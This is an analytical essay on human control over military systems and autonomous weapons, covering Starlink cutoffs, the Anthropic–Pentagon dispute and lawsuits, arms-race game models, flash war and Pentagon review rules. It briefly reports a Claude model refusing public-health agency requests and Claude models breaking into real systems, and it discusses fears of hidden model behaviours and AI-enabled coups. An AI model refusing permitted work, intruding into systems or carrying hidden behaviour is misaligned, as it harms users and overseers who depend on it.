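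### The F-35 "kill switch"

In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also ground the F-35 fighters it had sold their countries. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, told the newspaper Bild that a "kill switch" in the jet was more than a rumour.

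The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry said Switzerland could use its jets without anyone's consent. All three had an interest in reassuring the public, and a buyer cannot inspect all of the software. But nobody has produced evidence of a switch, and building one would be dangerous, because an enemy who found it might be able to ground a whole fleet.

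The United States has considerable power over F-35s even without a kill switch. The jets need American software updates, spare parts from a shared pool, and mission data files, which help them recognise enemy radars. Specialists prepare many of these files at a base in Florida. A jet with old files can still take off, but it is more likely to meet a radar it does not recognise. Israel negotiated unusual freedom to install its own systems, which suggests that buyers took this dependence seriously long before 2025.

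An embargo on parts and support works slowly and may not work completely. Iran bought 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution. Washington then imposed such an embargo, yet Iran flew the jets throughout its war with Iraq in the 1980s and kept some in service for decades. An embargo would therefore do little to help an exporter prevent a particular attack. It would probably matter more for an autonomous aircraft, because the aircraft's ability to recognise targets could go out of date as the enemy changed its equipment.

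### Starlink in Ukraine

A company that runs a communications service can act much faster. Since 2022, Ukrainian forces have relied on Starlink, a service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and have used it to steer some of their drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, and they lost their connection on the way. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the coast. Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. Isaacson accepted the correction. Under either account, the operators lost their connection to the boats.

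Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Citing three people familiar with the order, it said Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. Ukrainian troops lost contact with drones, and artillery units struggled to aim. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, a private citizen in another country interrupted the Ukrainian army's operations without the Ukrainian government's consent.

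SpaceX said in February 2023 that it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's control of drones through Starlink. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said it had never intended the service as a weapon. The Pentagon later signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over the terms.

The same power has helped Ukraine. Russian troops obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries and fitted some to drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals, which cut off many that Russian units were using. An army that wants its supplier to be able to cut off enemy terminals has to accept that the supplier could also cut off the army's own.

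Companies that sell a product outright keep less control. DJI, the Chinese maker of small camera drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies continued to get its drones through other sellers.

### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a similar argument over Anthropic's AI model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

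That autumn, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply chain risk" or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

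Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense), rather than any company, makes military decisions. He called partly autonomous weapons vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones, which take people out of the loop entirely, "may prove critical", but argued that the best current AI systems were too unreliable to power them. He argued that fully autonomous weapons would put American troops and civilians at risk and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

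Anthropic disclosed incidents that summer in which Claude models broke into real systems. These partly support the reliability argument, though nobody was testing a weapon. The reliability a model needs also depends on its task. A model that makes too many errors to pick out fighters in a town might be adequate against missiles over an empty sea.

### The Pentagon's objection

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should control military decisions, and it did not depend on whether Claude was reliable enough. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. In public he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that the law and the commander-in-chief set the limits on force, and that voters can hold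 a president to account but not a software company. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called him "a liar" with a "God complex".

Michael also raised a practical worry, writing in a memo that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A crew with a minute to decide about an incoming missile has no time for such a call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms. Even so, a vendor that can withhold or put conditions on critical technology may create an operational risk without intending sabotage, as the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's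 Ruling* argues. The institute, a think tank close to President Trump, filed a brief for the government.

The disagreement was real because American policy allows autonomous weapons after senior review, so the Pentagon could lawfully do some of what Anthropic prohibited. Each had a reasonable claim to judge part of the question, since the Pentagon has its own testers and knows the mission, while Anthropic knows more about how its model fails. However, only the Pentagon answers to an elected president.

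Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely. That would seem to exclude a ship's gun whose crew can stop it, but it leaves open whether a nominal supervisor is enough to exclude a weapon. A contract would have to specify this.

### The blacklist and two courts

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, so the military still had a supplier after Anthropic's refusal.

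The government later narrowed Hegseth's ban. Its lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic sued over both on 9 March, and the courts disagreed with each other.

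| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law for national security systems, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: three appeal judges leave it in force but speed up the case |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all its claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
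| Main reasons | Unlawful retaliation for criticism, no fair hearing, and no supply chain risk as the law defines it | The secretary had reasonable fears and stayed within his powers |

The courts disagreed about how much proof is needed that a supplier could interfere, beyond the fear that it might. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, which would have been a power like SpaceX's over Starlink. But Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what users type. Its two limits were contractual promises that it could not enforce by technical means.

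The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully read, and argued mainly that Anthropic's hostility in the press made the company untrustworthy. Lin thought the government's own conduct contradicted this argument. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

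The majority in Washington considered what Anthropic might do in future. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security work. Anthropic could do this without a back door, because it trains each new version before handing it over. The Pentagon tests new versions and would probably notice one that refused ordinary tasks, but it might miss a hidden behaviour that appeared only in rare conditions, as it might in a supply-chain attack.

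No court found that Anthropic had done this, and Lin saw no basis for thinking it would. Unintended refusals are a more ordinary problem. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the issue.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Newsday. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's wording pointed to different threats. The majority's defenders can reply that judges are poorly placed to overrule a defence secretary on security. In April the appeal judges had weighed the financial harm to one company against having a court manage military technology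 during an active conflict.

Neither ruling gives a company the right to dictate how the military uses its product. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, but she objected to punishing Anthropic in ways that went far beyond the loss of a contract.

The ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work, despite Anthropic's victory in California. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence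 for a forecast.

### Rulers who fear their own soldiers

Soldiers also have a veto, because they can refuse to fire. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent the troops under other officers. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group, which had fought for Russia in Ukraine, turned around and marched towards Moscow.

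Some rulers accept a weaker army in return for a more loyal one. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the governments of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia built parallel forces to watch their regular armies. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) argues that measures against coups, such as promoting officers for loyalty, often make armies fight worse.

Such rulers might plausibly value armed machines that cannot mutiny. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), warning that replacing soldiers with AI could let a small group seize power without winning over many people. This is still conjecture, because the evidence shows that rulers pay for loyalty, but not that any of them has bought autonomous weapons because they cannot mutiny.

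A ruler would also have reason to be cautious. Whoever held the codes would control the machines, so a plotter would need to win over only a few technicians instead of several regiments. A ruler might guard against this by splitting the fleet between rival agencies, as the governments Quinlivan studied did with their troops. Today's armed drones also cannot search a house or hold a street for a week, so for now a ruler would still need obedient soldiers.

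Elected governments might also want obedient machines. In February 1981, members of Spain's Civil Guard stormed parliament and held lawmakers at gunpoint overnight. A force of machines that obeyed only the lawful government could have made such a coup harder, but it would be dangerous if that government lost an election and refused to leave office.

### Armed groups and cheap weapons

Many armed groups already use weapons that they cannot control after placing them. In Afghanistan, insurgents buried bombs that went off when somebody stepped on or drove over a pressure plate. UN monitors recorded hundreds of civilian casualties from them in some years. Pressure plates were cheap and could not be jammed. A remote-controlled bomb would have let a fighter wait for a military vehicle, but somebody would have had to stay nearby, and foreign troops carried jammers that could block the signal.

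A group might accept a poorly controlled drone for the same reasons. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades in Iraq and Syria from modified commercial drones flown by people. Cheap onboard computers could now let a similar group attack without a skilled pilot or a radio link. This is a guess based on cost and past behaviour, and it may not fit every group. One that depends on local people for food and shelter risks losing that support if it kills them, and one with few drones may prefer a pilot who can save a weapon for a better target.

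Suppliers have limited power over armed groups that use their products. DJI used software to block flights over parts of Iraq and Syria in 2017, but people were already selling ways to remove such limits from its drones. States have also had trouble recovering weapons they supplied. The CIA gave Afghan fighters portable Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in the 1980s, then spent tens of millions of dollars in the 1990s trying to buy back the unfired ones.

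## Does competition push militaries to give up control?

An army that can afford well-controlled weapons may still give up some of that control if it expects a rival to do so. The argument for this has three premises. Autonomy makes a force faster and lets it use more weapons at once. Human override reduces that advantage. And rivals can't verify each other's restraint, so neither can safely wait for the other. Each side therefore removes human checks, even if both would prefer to keep them.

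### How strong the premises are

Speed matters much more in some fights than in others. A ship's crew that needs 40 seconds to check an incoming missile can't approve every shot if it has only 22 seconds to respond. Deciding half a minute sooner helps little when a drone is searching for parked trucks.

The number of weapons also matters, because one person can follow only a few at once. In 2023 the Pentagon planned, through its Replicator programme, to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that experts expected faster data processing and direct communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, while officials insisted that humans would always be in control. Both can be right if officials count supervision as control.

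Some human checks put an army at a greater disadvantage than others. Requiring a person to approve each shot slows every shot. A stop command delays nothing until somebody uses it, although its receiver is a weak point and operators will sometimes stop attacks that should have gone ahead. Competition should therefore push armies to give up approval long before they give up the ability to stop a weapon, except where jamming makes every radio link unreliable. The war in Ukraine fits this prediction only partly. Jamming apparently led Russia to build some drones without antennas, but it also led both armies to buy optical fibre, which keeps a pilot in control without a radio link.

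The premise about verification is the strongest. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but no satellite can show whether a person approves a drone's attacks, and a software update can remove the need for that approval after inspectors have left. A wreck without an antenna shows that nobody could have recalled the drone by radio, but that evidence is available only after the drone has attacked.

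Governments fill this gap with assumptions about their rivals. President Trump, in his June order on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), accused competitors of using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but cited no evidence. Whether or not the accusation is right, American officials who believe it will feel the same pressure to give up control.

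### Why commanders want control

Armies have strong reasons of their own to keep control. A commander has to coordinate each weapon with other units, and a weapon that might attack the wrong column can spoil the plan even if it works well on average. It may also kill friendly soldiers or draw another country into the war. American military leaders at a special forces conference in Tampa discussed both the benefits of AI and the need for human safeguards, according to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

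Militaries' decisions are better evidence than speeches of whether competition pushes them to give up control. The Pentagon chose not to field the LOCAAS weapon, even though it had passed its tests. In 2003, the US Air Force banned Patriots from firing without its permission, which left troops more exposed to ballistic missiles.

In the 1980s, Soviet engineers considered a more extreme system that would automatically launch a nuclear retaliation if the leadership died. But according to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the system they built, Perimeter, left the final decision to duty officers in a bunker.

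Control can also make a force faster. A commander might be 70% sure that a distant convoy is hostile and expect a scout's report in ten minutes. A missile would take 20 minutes to reach the convoy. If operators can recall the missile, the commander can launch it immediately and call it off if the scout reports that the convoy is civilian. Without a recall, the commander has to wait for the report, and the missile arrives ten minutes later, when the convoy may have reached cover.

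The US Navy has paid for this kind of flexibility. Later versions of its Tomahawk cruise missile have a two-way satellite link that lets operators retarget them in flight, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

Most of these examples come from armies that were not losing a war. In 2003 the coalition controlled the sky over Iraq and faced few ballistic missiles, so the Air Force could accept the risk of its ban. The same caution would be much riskier for an army that was short of pilots and under heavy jamming.

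### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy withdrew an earlier Tomahawk that could find its own target, so the missile seems to be a good test of whether competition pushes militaries to give up control. The Navy had developed this long-range anti-ship version in response to the growth of the Soviet fleet. It entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. The missile flew to the area where the crew expected an enemy ship, then followed a search pattern and looked for the ship with its own radar.

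A Tomahawk fired at a particular ship might not find it. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020) explains that the targeting data came from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders, and was usually less than an hour old. The missile flew at roughly 500 knots, so it took half an hour to reach its effective range of 250 nautical miles. An enemy ship at 30 knots could move 15 nautical miles in that time, or 45 if the data was already an hour old at launch. Designers added a receiver to detect the intended ship's radar, but it helped only if that radar was on.

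In one simulation in the 1980s, the Navy's 139 missiles did the following.

| Result | Missiles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended ship | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| Hit none of these | 61 | 44% |

The Navy had wanted 90% of the missiles to hit the intended ship. Half hit an enemy ship, which Naval Gazing considers a respectable result, and the mere possibility of an attack from beyond the horizon might have disrupted Soviet operations. But about one hit in ten was on a neutral ship, which in a real war could have turned neutral countries into enemies.

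The Navy's withdrawal of the missile can't show that caution outweighs competitive pressure, and if anything its timing favours the competition argument. The Navy kept the missile while the Soviet fleet was a threat and converted its stock to land-attack missiles as the Cold War ended, when the rivalry that might have justified the risk had faded. The Naval Institute's history attributes the missile's short life to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away. This partly supports the view that the Navy gave up the missile because it could not control it, but the difficulty had existed throughout the 1980s.

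Rivalry has since brought back this type of weapon, though not necessarily with the old lack of control. The Navy planned a new anti-ship Tomahawk with China's numerically superior fleet in mind, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The missile was to reach destroyers by the end of September 2025 and submarines the following spring, according to gCaptain's *US Navy To Field 'Game-Changer' Anti-Ship Tomahawk By September*. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, recorded no operational tests of it in the 2024 fiscal year. But the Navy now has better sensors than in 1982, and a satellite link like the one on other Tomahawks would let operators correct the missile's course.

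### A two-player game

A small game shows what has to be true for competition to make countries give up human control. Two countries each decide whether to keep or drop human override. The table gives one country's points.

| Its choice | If the other country keeps override | If the other country drops override |
|---|---|---|
| Keep override | 3 | 1 |
| Drop override | 4 | 2 |
| Drop override, minus 2 for its own accidents | 2 | 0 |

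If accidents don't reduce a country's score, dropping override is better by one point, whatever the other country does. Both countries therefore drop it and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If dropping override instead loses a country 2 points through its own accidents, keeping it is better by one point, again whatever the other country does. Both countries then keep it without needing a treaty.

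A country will drop override if it expects to lose less from its own accidents than the one point it gains. It may count too little of the harm, either because other people suffer it or because the country does not foresee it. Suppose one country's accidents do 4 points of harm, half to foreign civilians and half to the country itself, and the country foresees only a quarter of its own half. It expects to lose 0.5 points, so it drops override. If both countries reason like this, each expects to end up with 1.5 points but actually gets 0.

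Competition seems unlikely to remove the controls that protect an army's own troops, but controls that protect people on the other side of the front are at greater risk. The Patriot shootdowns killed American and British airmen, and US commanders tightened the rules during the war. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia killed Ukrainian civilians, which did very little harm to the Russian army. An army that depends on foreign aid, as Ukraine's does, has more to lose from harming people on the other side because its backers may object.

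Countries also make this choice repeatedly. In the version without accidents, a country that secretly drops override gains a point a year compared with mutual restraint until its rival finds out and does the same, then loses a point a year. If it can keep the secret for five years, the threat of retaliation will deter it only if it cares about what happens more than five years after discovery. Better verification would shorten the secret period and make restraint easier to sustain.

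Verification can matter even in a single round if being the only side with override would be disastrous. If that payoff is 0 instead of 1 and the penalty for accidents is 1.5, a country does better to keep override when it trusts its rival to keep it (3 points instead of 2.5), and to drop override when it expects its rival to drop it (0.5 points instead of 0). It is stable for both to keep override or for both to drop it, so a false belief about a rival could be enough to bring about the worse outcome. Trump's accusation about foreign oversight would be much more dangerous in this game than in the first.

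### A race in which everybody pays for the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. The teams know the exact risk of an accident and would suffer its full consequences, yet they take the risk anyway. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

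A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

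s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With µ = 1, full enmity and two teams, each chooses s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Two teams with half as much enmity would take no risk at all.

Surprisingly, knowing more can make the race more dangerous. For two teams and µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

| What the teams know | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
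|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% |

In the model, a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leading team cuts safety when it knows a rival is close behind. The harmful information is therefore about how capable a rival is. Inspections of weapons for human override would check how careful the rival is, so the model is not an argument against them.

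The model adds to the two-player game by showing that a country may suffer all the harm from its accidents, foresee them and still accept them because it thinks defeat would be just as bad. Ukraine, fighting for its survival, is closer to that position than the United States was in Iraq. In other respects, the model fits weapons poorly. It has one race, one prize and one possible disaster, while armies field weapons year after year and can learn from a small accident before a large one.

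### Flash war

Some accidents could be worse because machines on both sides react to each other. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) draw on Cold War lessons to argue that autonomous weapons are "bound to foment an arms race", which would make crises less stable and escalation more likely. An arms race doesn't have to end in an unwanted war, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz treats the two as separate outcomes in *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk hosted by the research organisation GovAI.

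The feared escalation at machine speed is called a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. This happened partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another.

A patrol of armed drones near a disputed border could mistake a reflection for a missile launch and fire a single shot at a rival patrol. If each side then fires two shots for every one it receives, the tenth reply will be 1,024 shots. At five seconds a reply, that takes 50 seconds, which is too fast for any minister to intervene. If each shot draws only 0.8 shots in return on average, the exchange ends after about five shots in total.

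Fast responses therefore lead to escalation only if the drones are programmed to return more fire than they receive and have enough ammunition to do so. With 40 shots on each side, both patrols would be out of ammunition after the sixth reply.

One answer to the flash-war argument is that a clash at machine speed doesn't have to escalate into war that quickly, because ships and brigades take hours or days to move and somebody has to order them to go. The danger is greatest where the pace depends mainly on how fast decisions are made, as in cyber attacks and short-range fights. Leaders may also find it easier to accept the loss of a machine than the loss of a person. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone.

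Governments may start more clashes if fewer people die in them. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start an offensive war. They expect this to make "low intensity" conflicts between well-matched rivals more likely, with a risk that some will grow into larger wars. A better stop button would not address this problem, because it doesn't depend on machines reacting too fast for people.

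A fast clash could also set off a slower one. If a cyber exchange damaged a network that carries warnings of nuclear attack, leaders might misread the damage as preparation for a first strike, even if they had hours to respond. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that new technologies can upset leaders' expectations in a crisis or make them overconfident, but that some could make crises more stable. For example, a government with an automatic air defence might be able to wait for better information because it expects to survive the first missiles.

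Financial markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply. In the 2010 crash, a five-second pause in one important futures contract helped stop the fall. Armies could program their weapons to stop after a set number of shots. But an exchange can halt all its traders together, while an army that pauses alone may let its enemy fire unopposed. Two armies would be safer agreeing on a pause in advance, though neither could easily inspect the other's software.

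The United States and China have stated one limit despite their rivalry. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, where a mistake could be ruinous for both countries. Neither government can fully verify the other's compliance. No flash war has happened, so estimates of its likelihood rest on analogy and argument.

### The June 2026 order and the testing cut

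Trump's order of 5 June 2026 directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires their AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A separate clause requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. The definition of controllability does not cover what a weapon should do when nobody can communicate with it.

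The order also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which officials must then review every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the order as a shift from caution to speed. It suggests that the update might relax reviews for lower-risk systems while retaining "human-in-the-loop requirements" for lethal ones, but the 2023 directive contains no such requirement. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) instead sees the order as part of a turn toward caution by an administration that had placed relatively few limits on AI companies.

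The text supports both readings, so budgets may be a better guide. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its testing office by two-thirds, while a Senate bill would give that office more to do. The office had already lost about half its authorised civilian posts by January 2026. Congress may reject the cut, and the armed services have their own testers.

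In the two-player game, a country foresees its accidents by testing. Cutting testing would make the harm from those accidents easier to overlook, while leaving the harm itself unchanged or increasing it. This proposal fits the competition argument better than any other American decision in 2026, even though it would not remove humans from any attack.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the US military's 12th combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as space. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Weeks, 2026) quotes Hegseth promising the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". Each armed service will also set up its own component of the command, according to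 *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders set out the schedule in a memo issued on 30 November, as reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

| Deadline | Step |
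|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct them to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new combatant command needs approval from Congress. According to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers without new legislation.

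Despite the command's name, most of the plan is about buying and adapting uncrewed systems faster. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth's lesson from Ukraine was that adaptation matters more than any one type of drone, and that he wants operators to work directly with engineers and entrepreneurs. The memo's mission statement calls for "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap weapons. A remotely piloted drone can do this, and the mission statement does not call for removing human decisions.

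### More drones or fewer human decisions

A military can buy many more drones and still have a person fly each one. Ukraine's contracts for 2024 averaged about 5,500 drones a day. If each pilot could fly five single-use drones a day, one after another, 1,100 pilots could use them all. The need for autonomy comes mainly from attacking with many drones at once, since 1,000 drones that arrive in the same minute need either 1,000 pilots or software that lets one person direct several. An army that buys drones faster than it trains pilots will also face pressure to automate. Purchase figures are therefore weak evidence of how much control people keep. Better evidence would be how many drones each operator directs, whether the drones can receive a stop command and who has to approve an attack.

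Little is publicly known about this in China's case. Its government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, but a parade can't show who chooses the targets. In papers for the UN, China has listed being impossible to stop among the features of an unacceptable weapon, which leaves it free to build autonomous weapons that somebody can stop. The Communist Party's insistence on commanding the army gives it another reason to keep the ability to stop them, though this is a guess about its motives.

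Russia and Ukraine provide better evidence because both are under the pressure the argument describes. Both have reportedly tried weapons that select their own targets, but more than four years into the full-scale war, they had used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets that people had chosen. Because of competition, many pilots could no longer stop an attack in its last seconds, but people still usually chose the target.

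## Laws and policies that require human control

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, so the limits on them come from the general law of war and from rules that governments write for their own forces. In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy of this kind, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

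The directive is mainly an approval procedure. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz, who oversaw the revision at the Pentagon, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces.

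### The two senior reviews

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before troops can use it in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding review. The table simplifies what they have to verify.

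| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | The controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
| Unintended attacks | The design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target | Engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Interference | The design includes anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity | Those protections are in place, and somebody monitors for changes that could cause failures |
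| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon, including against possible enemy actions |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Formal development begins only after engineers have done much of the early design work, so a team can build experimental prototypes before the development review. But giving a prototype to a unit for real operations counts as fielding, even if the Pentagon never formally adopts it.

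A later version of a weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. An update that let a remotely piloted drone search for its own targets would also need both reviews, because the directive covers autonomous modifications of non-autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether retraining requires new reviews, because a vision model retrained on new pictures may have the same purpose and targets but make different mistakes, and the directive does not define "substantially". The armed service that owns the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, and can ask a working group whether a review is needed.

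### Exempt weapons and the waiver

Four classes of weapon need only the ordinary approvals for military equipment:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment.

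The supervised weapons are exempt from the two senior reviews only if they attack equipment, as a gun that shoots down missiles does. The directive does not forbid a gun that picks out soldiers approaching a base, but such a gun needs both reviews.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles did not exist in 2012. It makes sense to let an uncrewed boat shoot down a missile, but if the communications link fails, nobody is on board to switch off its gun.

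Any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The 2012 version did not allow officials to waive the legal review, but the 2023 version does. This may change little, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires a legal review of every weapon the department acquires. A weapon with a waiver also still has to meet the cybersecurity and deactivation requirements, but three senior officials no longer have to check that it does. Congress has since included a provision on the waiver in a recent defence act, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI.

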